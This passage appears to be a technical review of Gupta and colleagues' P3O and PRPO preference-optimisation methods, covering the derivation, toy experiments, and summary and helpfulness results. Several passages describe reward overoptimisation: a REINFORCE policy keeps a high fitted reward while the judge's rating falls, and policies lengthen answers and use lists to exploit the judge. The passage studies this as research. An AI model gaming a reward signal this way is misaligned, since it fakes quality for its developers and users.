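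P3O, from Gupta and colleagues, is for preferences that may follow no reward. Its starting point is their restricted game, in which the policy plays against the worst covered opponent under the worst plausible preference function. They reach a trainable algorithm in six steps:

1. Replace the hard limit on the opponent with a KL penalty. A fraction α of the penalty measures distance from the data policy, and the rest measures distance from the reference policy.
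2. Solve for the opponent. Its probability for y is proportional to π_ref(y)^(1−α) · π_data(y)^α · exp(−p(π, y)/β), where p(π, y) is the policy's win rate against y. This step is exact if the opponent may be any policy.
3. Replace that opponent with a moving average of the learner's own past policies, mixed with the data policy if α is above zero. The exact expression contains the logarithm of an average, which small batches estimate with bias.
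4. Replace the threshold on the plausible set with a penalty of weight λ.
5. Measure the penalty as the KL divergence from the fitted preference model p̂ on sampled pairs, so that training no longer needs the labelled data.
6. Take one gradient step on each network at a time, instead of solving the inner problem.

The policy therefore maximises, and the preference network minimises,

p(π, π̄) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · KL(p̂ ‖ p),

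where π̄ is the averaged opponent. (Gupta and colleagues print the last term with a minus sign, which would push the preference network away from p̂, contrary to their description.) PRPO is the same algorithm with a Bradley-Terry reward in place of a general preference function.

Step 3 weakens the theory most because it replaces the worst-case value with an upper bound, which a policy can raise without improving its worst case. It also limits the opponent more than step 1 does. At β = 10⁻⁵, the value used in the language-model experiments, the formula in step 2 can change a response's relative weight by a factor of up to e^100,000, so the exact opponent could switch to practically any text. The moving average prevents this because it contains only responses that the learner has recently given.

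### Small problems with a known answer

Gupta and colleagues tested the objective from step 2 by brute force on problems with three responses. They drew 500 comparisons, varied the third response's share of the data from 0 to 20%, and searched a grid of policies, opponents and preference functions. They scored each policy by its lowest true win rate against the covered responses.

With α = 0.1, the pessimistic policy did consistently well when the rare response was bad, particularly when it was very rare. When the rare response was good, ignoring uncertainty sometimes worked better, because even a few comparisons could reveal its quality. Gupta and colleagues call α = 0.1 a safe default.

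These tests made the plausible set just wide enough to contain the true preferences, which a developer could not do in practice. The penalty also restricted the opponent only mildly. The reference policy was uniform, so at α = 0.1 a response that makes up 0.1% of the data still has a 21% share of the distribution that the penalty keeps the opponent close to. Only a response absent from the data has a share of zero.

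### Summaries and helpful answers

The larger experiments used two tasks. For Reddit summaries, the policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters and the preference model had 3 billion. For helpful dialogue, the policy, reward and preference models were all based on PaLM and had 8 billion parameters. Gemini 1.5 Flash compared each answer with the starting model's answer, seeing the pair in both orders. The baselines were DPO, REINFORCE (a simple policy-gradient method applied to the fitted reward) and Nash-EMA, a method from Munos and colleagues that trains against a moving average of past policies but keeps the preference model fixed.

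On summaries, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates than all three baselines, and P3O did better than PRPO. Their win rates did not decline with further training, while DPO's fell substantially. Measured by the fitted reward, REINFORCE appeared to do at least as well as the pessimistic methods. With a weak KL penalty, REINFORCE's fitted reward stayed near the maximum while the judge's rating kept falling, which is standard overoptimisation.

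Nash-EMA and P3O did about equally well on helpfulness against the starting model, and Nash-EMA won when the two were compared directly. But the answers from Nash-EMA and REINFORCE became 40–50% longer than P3O's. REINFORCE formatted nearly all its answers as lists, and Nash-EMA more than half. When Gupta and colleagues told the judge to prefer answers that were helpful but not too wordy, P3O and PRPO clearly beat Nash-EMA.

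The results therefore depend partly on the choice of judge. For summaries, the instructions asked for brevity, which favours the methods that did not lengthen their output. Gupta and colleagues also tuned every method on this judge's ratings, so the comparison shows each method at its best, not how it would perform if developers had to choose settings without a reliable judge. They also report KL divergence inconsistently. In the main text, they write that REINFORCE stayed closer to the starting model than P3O on summaries, but in the caption to their plot, they write that the pessimistic methods stayed closer.

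All the reported language-model runs used α = 0, so only the three-response problems provide evidence for explicitly tying the opponent to the data policy. Gupta and colleagues justify this setting by saying that the reference and data policies were similar. The similarity is less obvious for the helpfulness task, where the recorded answers came from Anthropic's models and the reference policy was an instruction-tuned PaLM.

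### What such runs can test

A worst-case guarantee covers every problem that meets its assumptions, so good results on two datasets cannot confirm it. Bad results would not refute it either, because the algorithm used in the experiments only approximates the one in the lemma, in several ways. The experiments can still test whether training the preference model against the policy reduces overoptimisation.

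Nash-EMA is the closest control for P3O, since it also has a moving-average opponent but keeps its preference model fixed. Its answers are longer and list-heavy, which suggests that P3O's moving adversary removes some of the errors that a policy can exploit. However, Nash-EMA also used different KL penalties, which may account for some of the difference. Running P3O with its preference model frozen and everything else unchanged would isolate the adversary's effect.

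The tuning results are another reason to run this test. A larger λ keeps the preference network closer to the fitted one, which makes the method less pessimistic. On summaries, Gupta and colleagues tried seven values from 1 to 64 and chose 32. On helpfulness, they tried 32 and 64 and chose 64. Both choices were at or near the least pessimistic end of the range, and the sweep did not include values large enough to show where the benefit of pessimism disappears.
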